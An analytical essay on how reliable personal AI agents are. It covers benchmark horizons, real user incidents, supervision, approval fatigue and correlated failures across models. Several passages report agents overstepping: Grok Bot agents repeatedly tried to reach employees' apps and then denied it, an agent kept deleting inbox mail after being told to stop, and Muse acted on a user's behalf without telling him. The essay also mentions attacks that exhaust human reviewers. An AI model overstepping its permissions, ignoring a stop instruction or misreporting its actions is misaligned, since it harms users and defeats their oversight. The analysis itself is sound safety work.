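All of these time horizons are a weak guide to how reliably an agent will handle a personal task such as rebooking a flight. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work.

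Task length may also matter less for errands than for long projects. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that among tasks that take a person about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Many personal errands fall within that range. If the same pattern holds for them, knowing that a rebooking takes a person ten minutes would not help much in predicting whether an agent will complete it.

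Results from AI companies' own work suggest that agents' reliability depends heavily on the type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

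Naam uses such data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times outside testers, who may need an hour or more for work that an employee who knows the project well finishes in minutes. Naam estimates that this difference is at most tenfold, too small to explain the whole gap. Neither the benchmark nor the office data covers personal errands, so the size of the gap for a consumer's agent is unknown.

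### Failures in everyday use

Most published evidence about personal agents in ordinary life is anecdotal. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a start-up, described one case in an article carried by Mint. He had used Grok Bot since August without trouble. One agent handled his personal finances and could read his bank accounts but not move money, and another was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The finance agent then posted his bank balances, his regular bills and the costs of a house project to a team Slack. Mac learned of it from an employee. The agent had confused group chats with similar names after an ambiguous instruction. Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

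Read-only access protected Mac's money but not his privacy, because an agent that can read a secret and post a message can disclose the secret. His earlier good experience was also weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than it must have felt. An agent that completes 100 similar tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of around 3%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing all 100.

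Other users in the same article had milder problems. Annica Benning said her Instinct assistant works perfectly 90% of the time, but it bought her a bikini she had not approved. It normally sends a link for approval before charging a credit card, but this purchase used store credit. It also booked a dinner for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about them. While organising a 13-year-old's birthday party, Muse merged two guests with the same first name.

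An average success rate would count each of these as one failure, the same as Mac's, but the Princeton scales distinguish them. The bikini purchase broke a rule and did modest harm, the guest list was simply wrong, and the Slack post was a serious disclosure that nobody could fully take back. Benning's 90% is an impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show whether her agent would repeat the same mistakes.

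Pan and colleagues recommend using stories like these to identify causes, but not reporting failure rates unless someone has also recorded how much people used the system. The stories suggest a cause worth testing. Mac's agent and the party organiser's agent each confused two things with the same or similar names, which a person who knew the family or the company would probably have told apart.

A trial at Meta comes closer to providing a success rate. Muse can telephone American businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. In the trial, Meta gave half of its employees a version that could pass requests to trained human callers. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam) relays a Reuters report on internal posts about the results. A Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95 to 98% of the time and that calls made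 only by AI succeeded less often. The report gives no figure for the AI calls, and the human callers may have handled easier or harder requests than the AI did, so it is good evidence that a gap exists but not of its size.

Even trained people failed in 2 to 5 of every 100 calls, and that rate is a fairer standard for a telephone agent than perfection. Some of the AI's failures had little to do with its ability. One employee wrote that an insurance company kept hanging up once it recognised an AI caller, and a better model might not change that. When people made the calls, employees worried that contractors would see private information.

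Human help can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. In 2019, Google said that people started about a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, its telephone booking system, and had to step in on 15% of the calls the AI started. The AI therefore handled only about 64% of calls alone, but a customer who got a table would have counted the call as a success either way.

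## How reliable must an agent be, and how far can its user's checking help?

How reliable an agent must be depends on how much harm its failures do and whether someone catches them in time. A telephone agent that fails on one restaurant booking in three is a nuisance, provided someone is there to take over the call. The same failure rate would be intolerable in an agent that pays the rent.

### How errors build up over a long task

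An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any single step can still fail often on long tasks. Rebooking a cancelled flight, for example, involves many small steps, such as opening the airline's notice, reading the calendar and comparing fares. If a task has 50 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and one mistake spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%.

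The result improves a great deal if the agent software notices and repairs mistakes as it goes along:

| Share of step errors repaired | Errors left per step | Chance that a 50-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 60.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 95.1% |
| 98% | 0.02% | 99.0% |

These figures assume that every repair works. If each repair is a second attempt with the same 1% chance of failing, success in the 90% row drops slightly, to 94.7%.

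The software could instead check the finished result and start again if it is wrong. If each attempt has a 60.5% chance of success, three full attempts would produce at least one good result 93.8% of the time. As with any pass@k figure, retrying helps only if the check can recognise a bad result and the failed attempts do no harm.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the arrival date will probably carry that mistake into everything that follows. Some slips, such as opening the wrong email first, don't matter. The 60.5% figure shows how quickly small error rates compound, but it would be a poor forecast of any actual product's reliability.

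### Setting limits by the harm

The number of users matters too. If 10 million users each delegated five tasks a day to a service, it would handle 50 million tasks daily. If one task in 10,000 ended in a serious failure, such as a large mistaken payment, there would be 5,000 serious failures every day. The number of users in this example is close to the number of Muse accounts in October, but the other figures are invented.

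At the same rate, an individual user would experience one serious failure about every five and a half years, with roughly a one in six chance of at least one in any given year. She might reasonably accept that in exchange for the time she saves, but the company that has to fix 5,000 serious failures a day might not.

A limit on failures should also reflect what each one costs. As another illustration, suppose a user would accept an average loss of two cents per task, which comes to about $36 a year at five tasks a day. Dividing two cents by the cost of a failure gives the highest failure rate she should accept:

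| Task | Assumed cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to put the bins out | $2 | 1 in 100 |
| Payment for a nonrefundable ticket | $400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Appointment with a medical specialist | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last cost is the hardest to defend, because the harm of a delayed diagnosis can't really be measured in money. Averages also treat one ruined life as equal to a large enough number of missed bin collections, which few people would accept. Safety engineers therefore usually sort failures into classes by severity and limit how often each class may occur. The usual guidance for large airliners allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a failure that could cause a crash, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause such a failure.

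The type of task is only a rough guide to how serious an error is. Missing a reminder to take heart medicine belongs in the same category as missing a medical appointment, and a wrong $3 payment belongs with forgetting to put the bins out. How soon the user will notice the error also matters. She will see the full bin the next morning, and a wrong payment will appear on her statement while she may still be able to dispute it. An appointment booked for the wrong month could look fine until she arrives at the clinic.

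Strict limits are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 20,000, someone would need to observe about 60,000 tasks without a failure. At five tasks a day, that would take a user almost 33 years. The imaginary service would handle that many tasks in under two minutes, but its provider would still have to find out whether any had failed.

### What remains after the user checks

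A user can tolerate a less reliable agent if she catches its mistakes. If a task fails with probability p and she catches a fraction d of the failures in time, the remaining failure rate is:

p(1 − d)

If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, its user would have to catch 95% of its failures to meet the ticket limit of 1 in 20,000. If it fails once in 100 tasks, she would have to catch 99.5%.

"In time" means early enough to prevent the harm. Annica Benning caught an unwanted dinner booking that her Instinct assistant had made. Mint reports that she told the agent to cancel it and had it persuade the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. That failure counts towards d, as does the mistake in the birthday guest list, which the boy's mother corrected after checking the list herself. Both women had information the agent lacked or had overlooked, and still had time to use it.

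The best available measurement of d for ordinary users comes from a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through an imaginary day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, including two that read private financial data or personal messages. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

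The people who judged every action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones, so d was about 0.6. The AI reviewer let through about 46%. The group with standing rules did worst, letting through about 60%, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group when the agent asked about them.

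If d were 0.6, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would still cause harm once in 2,500, eight times the limit for the ticket. But the experiment can't establish the real value of d. Participants had none of their own money or data at stake, so they may have been careless. On the other hand, more than a third of the proposed actions were unrequested, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than most users have. Some may also have approved an extra action because they liked it, which Yan would still count as a miss. The result does show that asking for permission every time doesn't guarantee protection.

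### Why a better agent can get worse supervision

A more reliable agent may not always leave fewer errors, because p and d may be linked. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. She studied the people who supervise automated industrial plants, and also drew examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate such work partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

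Bainbridge's first main argument is that people are bad at watching for rare events. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators write down instrument readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Her second is that skills fade when people don't use them. An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may have to take control just when something unusual is happening and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned to run them by hand, and that later supervisors would not have that experience.

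If a user checks less carefully as her agent improves, she could lose the benefit of the improvement. Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks and its wary user catches 90% of the failures, so she misses failures on 0.1% of tasks. A new version fails only 0.2% of tasks, a fifth as many, but after months without trouble she catches only 40% of the failures. She now misses failures on 0.12% of tasks and suffers slightly more harm than before.

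The comparison with industrial plants has limits. A plant operator may have to check a machine that does the whole job better than he could, but a traveller knows better than any model whether she would accept a 5 a.m. departure. She also usually has time to check. Bainbridge noted that automatic shutdown is the simple answer where stopping is easy and cheap. That rules out an aircraft in flight but includes many errands, such as sending an email that can wait overnight.

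People who use personal agents could still get worse at checking the agents' work as they lose practice, though nobody has measured this. Someone who hasn't booked a flight for three years may forget which airports need a long connection and approve an itinerary she would once have rejected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that people who supervise agents should regularly do the underlying work without AI. An employer can schedule that, but few people will book every fifth personal trip by hand to stay in practice.

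### Too many prompts, too little information

Frequent requests for approval wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Since these are all reports of trouble, they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that would exploit this weakness by tiring out reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

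A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an approval rate of 93% for agents' permission prompts, but a perfectly attentive user whose agent proposes one bad action in 100 would approve 99%. A better measure of attention is the share of bad actions that people refuse, which an overall approval rate cannot show.

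For the same reason, developers should be careful about having software learn a user's preferences from her past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the job. If an agent treats these approvals as signs of trust, it will ask less often just as its user is paying less attention.

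Other prompts fail because they leave out what the user needs to know. In 31 of the 290 file reports, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effects. One short command looked routine but ran a separate script that could contain anything. Personal agents' prompts can have the same problem even when they use plainer language. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a user might approve a message telling a buyer that she will be away until Sunday, having forgotten that the agent gave the same buyer her address an hour earlier. Each preview looks harmless, but together the messages tell a stranger when her home will be empty.

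### Three cases in which checking failed

In the first case, Instinct bought a bikini with Benning's store credit, as Benning told Katherine Bindley of The Wall Street Journal in the article that Mint carried. Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked the assistant for alternatives from the same shop. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she got an email confirming the purchase and couldn't cancel the order. She thinks the purchase bypassed the approval link because it used store credit. The article includes no account from Instinct. If she is right, her attentiveness made no difference, because whether the software needed her approval depended on the method of payment, while she wanted a say in any purchase.

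In the second case, the user did give permission, but for more than he realised. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes his Threads post, which describes how Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard and gave the buyer his address. The buyer drove half an hour to get there. Muse then messaged him "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account while Robb was out, and told Robb about it only after the buyer had left angry.

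TechRadar reported that Muse had shared the address without permission. But Robb later told the Associated Press that he had chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Gadget Flow's *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse* adds that the prompt also offered an "Allow One Time" button, and that "always allow" covered every future Marketplace reply.

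A standing permission like this reduces d to almost zero for everything it covers, because the user sees nothing until afterwards. A second automatic check may not help either. Meta describes a separate security agent that compares Muse's actions with the user's permissions. If Robb's permission covered the address, that check could have worked correctly and still let the message through. The permission does not explain another failure, in which Muse suggested on a different listing that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that this was an error.

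The third case concerns an agent's reports of its own behaviour. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that two Grok Bot agents had made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on its employees' accounts, including email, calendars and Slack. None of the attempts reached any employee data. One owner warned a bot four times against acting independently, but the following morning it went through all its past app connections. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, which relays NewCore's blog post, reports that Grok Bot denied what it had done. NewCore has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous, so its account would be stronger with independent confirmation.

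A false report is particularly damaging because it reaches the user just when she would otherwise look for a problem. Bainbridge noted that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An agent that denies its actions hides its failure. The remedy is to check a record that the model did not write, as with the Delta passenger's return flight. Meta says that Muse keeps a full record of its actions and of every permission the user has approved. That should help with disputes, provided the software logs the actions directly and does not rely on the model's description of them.

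Telling an agent to be careful is no substitute for such controls. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox. She was watching, spotted the problem and told it to stop, but it carried on.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on how supervision changes with experience. The data come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

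Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That reading is reasonable, and it suggests that not everyone who turns off the prompts has stopped supervising.

The study does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, the person already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The study did not count the mistakes people missed, so nobody can calculate d from it.

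Other figures suggest that supervision decreases as the work gets more complex. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half hour Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watch, although the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

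These results may not carry over well to personal agents. Nearly all the work in Claude Code is programming. A programmer can test the result before releasing it, but a traveller can't try out a ticket before her agent buys it. She is also less likely to watch her agent, since much of its appeal is that it works while she does something else.

### Asking less often about more important things

The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is for agents to ask about fewer actions and choose them better. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its data give the argument some support. Only 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared irreversible. If agents asked about only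 those, a user who would otherwise get 1,000 approval requests would get eight.

The share is probably higher for a personal agent, which spends more of its time sending messages and buying things. Even so, a hypothetical example shows the potential gain. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. Five are important, and a mistake in one of them does 100 times as much harm as a mistake in one of the other 95.

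- If the agent asks about all 100 and its tired user catches half the mistakes, the expected harm is about 3 units.
- If it asks only about the important five and she catches 90% of the mistakes in those, the expected harm is about 1.5 units, even though every other mistake goes through.

Selective approval halves the harm here with a twentieth of the prompts. This result depends on the assumptions that the user pays more attention when the agent asks less often and that the software picks the right five actions.

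Yan's experiment casts some doubt on the first. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people approved more of the unrequested actions, and there was no clear time saving overall once setting up the rules was counted. The experiment only partly tests selective approval, because 11 prompts for 18 actions is still a lot, and writing the rules may have made people feel already protected. A fairer test would have participants use their own accounts for several weeks and ask them to approve one or two serious actions a day.

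The bikini and the keyboard illustrate the second difficulty. Instinct's check covered credit cards but missed store credit, while Robb's permission grouped harmless replies about a keyboard with the disclosure of his address. Both products already asked selectively, but they drew the line in the wrong place. A better rule would be based on an action's consequences, requiring approval to spend money by any payment method or to give a stranger the user's home address in any app.

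Agents could also decide for themselves when to ask. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can recognize difficulty to some extent. But in the Princeton results, agents were often poor at telling their failures from their successes. Letting agents ask when they are unsure can therefore supplement a fixed list of serious actions that require the user's approval, but cannot safely replace it.

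Providers could find out whether any of this works by measuring d directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes planting test errors, or canaries, for people to catch, and treating misses as a sign that they need a break, a change of task or retraining. A personal agent could occasionally show its user a preview with the wrong date, then reveal the test and block the action if she approved it. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy people's trust in it. Revealing each test immediately might avoid that, but it would add prompts, so providers would have to run the tests sparingly.

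## Do agents fail independently or together?

A user can protect herself from her agent's mistakes by checking its work, but the airline and the provider may still have to deal with thousands of other people's agents making the same mistake on the same morning.

Such a common-cause failure could come from an error in the underlying model, a faulty update or a broken connector. The examples below are hypothetical.

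A model error can affect many people without affecting them at the same time. Suppose a model often misreads arrival dates on overnight flights. If people ask for such flights at random, its agents will misbook roughly the same number of travellers every day, as they would if the agents had nothing in common. The error causes a surge only when something gives many users the same task at once, such as a storm that cancels a whole evening's departures.

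**A faulty update** can make agents fail together without an outside event such as a storm, because it changes every agent at about the same time. This can happen even when the update lowers the overall failure rate. Suppose a million people each have one standing task, and the agent fails at 1% of these tasks. A new version fixes 6,000 of the 10,000 failing tasks but breaks 4,000 that used to work. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the provider can truthfully say that the agent has improved. But on the same morning 4,000 people lose a task that had always worked, and many of them will have stopped checking it.

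**A broken connector** can affect customers of competing providers. Suppose an airline changes the format of its booking data, and a popular connector starts to report every flight as full. Any agent that uses the connector will look for another airline, whichever model it runs on. In the Princeton tests, most agents coped well with faulty tools, but each fault had only a 20% chance of occurring, so a second attempt would probably have worked. Retrying the airline connector would give the same wrong answer.

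### Why the average hides the difference

Suppose N people each delegate one task a day and each task fails with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two users' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The average number of failures is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average, is:

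Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance when failures are independent. The bracket accounts for correlation between pairs of users. Each user forms a pair with N − 1 others, and each correlated pair adds a little to the variance. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so even a tiny correlation has a large effect.

The formula gives these results for the earlier example of a million users and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

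| Correlation (r) | If one user's task fails, chance that another's does too | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1001% | 1,000 | 45 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11% | 1,000 | 318 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 1,000 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 31,607 |

If the correlation between any two users' agent failures is only 0.01, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures across a million users is about 100 times as large as it would be if failures were independent. Even with that correlation, two friends who used the same agent would almost never see it fail for both of them on the same day.

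The standard deviation still leaves out a lot. Here are two imaginary services, each with an average of 1,000 failures a day and a correlation of about 0.01:

- The first has about 11,000 failures on one day in 11 and none on the other days.
- The second has about 900 failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and about 100,900 on the remaining day.

The first provider will soon learn to keep extra staff on call, while the second will see steady, slightly better-than-average service until its first bad day.

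The Princeton researchers tested each task five times, which doesn't show whether a million users' agents will fail on the same day. A provider could estimate r from its own records by comparing the variance in daily failures with Np(1 − p). Even a year of records could mislead, because the second service has a 69% chance of having no bad days in a year, and its estimate of r would then be close to zero.

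### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Agents on one provider's service share almost everything, so it is easy to explain why they fail together. It is less obvious whether agents that run on different companies' models do too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines this with three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HuggingFace, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford University's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions.

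Two good models will often agree because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

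More accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only 0.022, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 0.055. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common. Models from different companies can also be connected in ways that aren't obvious. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

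These figures describe whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't estimate r, which depends on how often two users' tasks fail together. The figures matter most when one model checks another, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grading model overstated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

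The models in the study are several generations old, and none of the tasks involved agents. A multiple-choice question on Helm has only three wrong answers, while an agent can get a flight booking wrong in many ways.

### How much agreement is too much?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges this kind of result. Monoculture occurs when the same system or very similar ones make many decisions. The researchers, one of whom also worked on the 2025 study, argue that measuring it requires first deciding how much agreement to expect from independent models.

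Two models can make more errors on the same questions than their overall accuracy would suggest, simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4% of the questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the hard half each model has a 60% chance of success, independently of the other. Each still scores 80%, but both are now wrong on 8% of the questions, twice the rate expected from unrelated errors.

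Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

That does not prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models appeared almost unrelated. The correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

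Jo and colleagues find some evidence of monoculture among the models on HuggingFace, which share structure that question difficulty doesn't explain. The models form two groups that seem to match who made the models and how, but don't match differences in accuracy or subject knowledge. For Helm, they say the data can't show whether the models share such structure.

Why agents fail together matters less to users than to researchers. A user is equally stuck whether every agent on the market fails because the task is hard or because they all share a quirk. The cause does affect the remedy, since a more varied set of models can protect against a shared quirk, but only better models can handle a task that is too hard for all of them.

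Newer studies broadly agree with Kim and colleagues and have similar weaknesses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 recent models answer ten sets of questions five times each. The average agreement on wrong answers was about 0.17 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.09 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Their baseline accounts for wrong answers that all models tend to choose, but apparently doesn't fully account for question difficulty.

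Their measure of similarity could help in choosing a backup model. They compressed the models' replies to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts, much as a computer makes a zip file. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose replies shared fewer patterns also shared fewer errors. A standard measure of similarity in meaning, used alone, predicted almost nothing about shared errors.

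The correlation between models' errors varies widely with the models compared. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure also needs a baseline, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while errors within a cluster of other models correlated at 0.90. A user's second agent might therefore give a nearly independent opinion or mostly repeat the first.

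Evidence from agent tasks is thin, and none of it gives a correlation between different agents' failures. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) analysed 131 airline-service cases in which an agent appeared to succeed but had gone wrong along the way. Most of the violations by the Chinese model Kimi-K2 concerned the airline's policies, while Mistral's model stood out for errors such as miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found that all three models it tested made some of the same mistakes, such as acting on data without first checking what it contained, though some models did this far more often than others. The differences in the kinds of mistakes are mildly encouraging, but agents could still fail at the same time, because two agents can get the same refund wrong in different ways.

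### Can a more accurate shared system do more harm?

Even without a sudden fault, sharing a system can lead to worse outcomes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

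As a simplified example of how this can go wrong, suppose there is one excellent candidate among hundreds of unsuitable ones. A firm's own ranking puts her first 70% of the time, and the algorithm does so 85% of the time. When either ranking does not put her first, it places her far down the list.

- **If both firms use their own rankings**, the second firm gets a fresh chance to spot her when the first has missed her. One of them hires her 91% of the time.
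- **If both firms use the algorithm**, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. One of them hires her only 85% of the time.

Each firm still has a good reason to choose the algorithm. If its competitor uses the algorithm, a firm has a 42.5% chance of hiring her if it does the same and about a 40% chance if it uses its own ranking. If its competitor uses its own ranking, the firm's chance is about 55% with the algorithm and 46% without it. Both firms therefore switch, and each one's chance falls from 45.5% to 42.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, even when all the firms act sensibly and the algorithm works as intended.

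In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, in a broader version of the model, firms choosing for themselves lose at most half of the best possible total value. The result holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the sources are systematically biased, the guarantee weakens, and with unlimited bias it disappears.

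Shared scoring may even benefit the people being scored. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms and many applicants, who have preferences among the firms. If all firms use the same scores, an applicant who does well with one firm does well with all of them and can choose her favourite, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. The number of people without a job doesn't change, because the number of jobs is fixed.

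Firms do worse with a shared score because one mistake can make every firm reject a strong applicant. If many firms score her separately, at least one will probably see that she is strong. She might prefer separate scores if she is worried about having no job, and a shared score if she mainly wants a job at her favourite firm.

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to test the exclusion problem in a simulated market where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each picked their quarter at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate because some applicants are a poor match for the job, but using several models did not give applicants 20 independent chances.

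These results apply to personal agents only where users compete for something scarce, such as the last seats on a flight. That competition also raises the separate problem of crowding. If a million people each want to renew their own car insurance, one person's success takes nothing from another's. In such cases, a more accurate shared model is better on average, and when the provider finds a fault in one person's renewal, it can fix it for everyone. The remaining objection to sharing a model is that it can fail for many people on the same day.

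### A model of a fleet that shares one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse those bad days with tools from banking. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though they write in a personal capacity. They consider a fleet, meaning a large group of agents built on one underlying model, and divide the harm from each agent into two parts:

harm from one agent = shared shock + the agent's own errors

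The shared shock is usually zero, but occasionally it hits the whole fleet at once, as a bad model update could. The risk measure is expected shortfall, which here is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases.

In their illustration, the shock has a 3% chance of occurring and, if it does, adds 1 unit of harm per agent. Each agent's own errors add 0.15 units on average, so the expected harm is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 units per agent.

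In a very large fleet, the agents' own errors average out to almost exactly 0.15 units per agent, but the shock doesn't average out. It occurs in 3% of cases, all of them among the worst 5%, so it is present in three fifths of those worst cases. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units per agent, more than four times the expected harm. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this figure remains however large the fleet grows. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15.

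The theorem is sound, but it assumes that a shock can strike the whole fleet, so it isn't evidence that real agents fail together or of how often they do. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. All their numbers are illustrative, and they describe calibration (finding realistic values) as largely unsolved. The most important value is also the hardest to estimate, because a fleet may have had only one fleet-wide shock in its history, or none.

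Their example can be extended to show what diversity might achieve. Suppose users are spread evenly over several models, each with its own independent 3% chance of a shock:

| Number of models | Expected harm per agent | Expected shortfall per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Very many | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Spreading users across models reduces the harm on the worst days but leaves the average user's expected harm at 0.18. Using two models instead of one helps surprisingly little, because a shock to either still harms half the users, and such shocks happen almost twice as often. The benefit also depends on the shocks being independent. Nagaraj and Lee show that when agents copy one another more under stress, a form of herding, they can develop a shared risk even if each runs on a different model.

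### What would switching providers achieve?

Switching providers probably helps somewhat with errors in the models themselves, but much less than a user might expect. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mix of standard questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.528 if they came from the same provider and 0.459 if they came from different ones. On a harder set of questions, the correlations were 0.402 and 0.380, a smaller gap.

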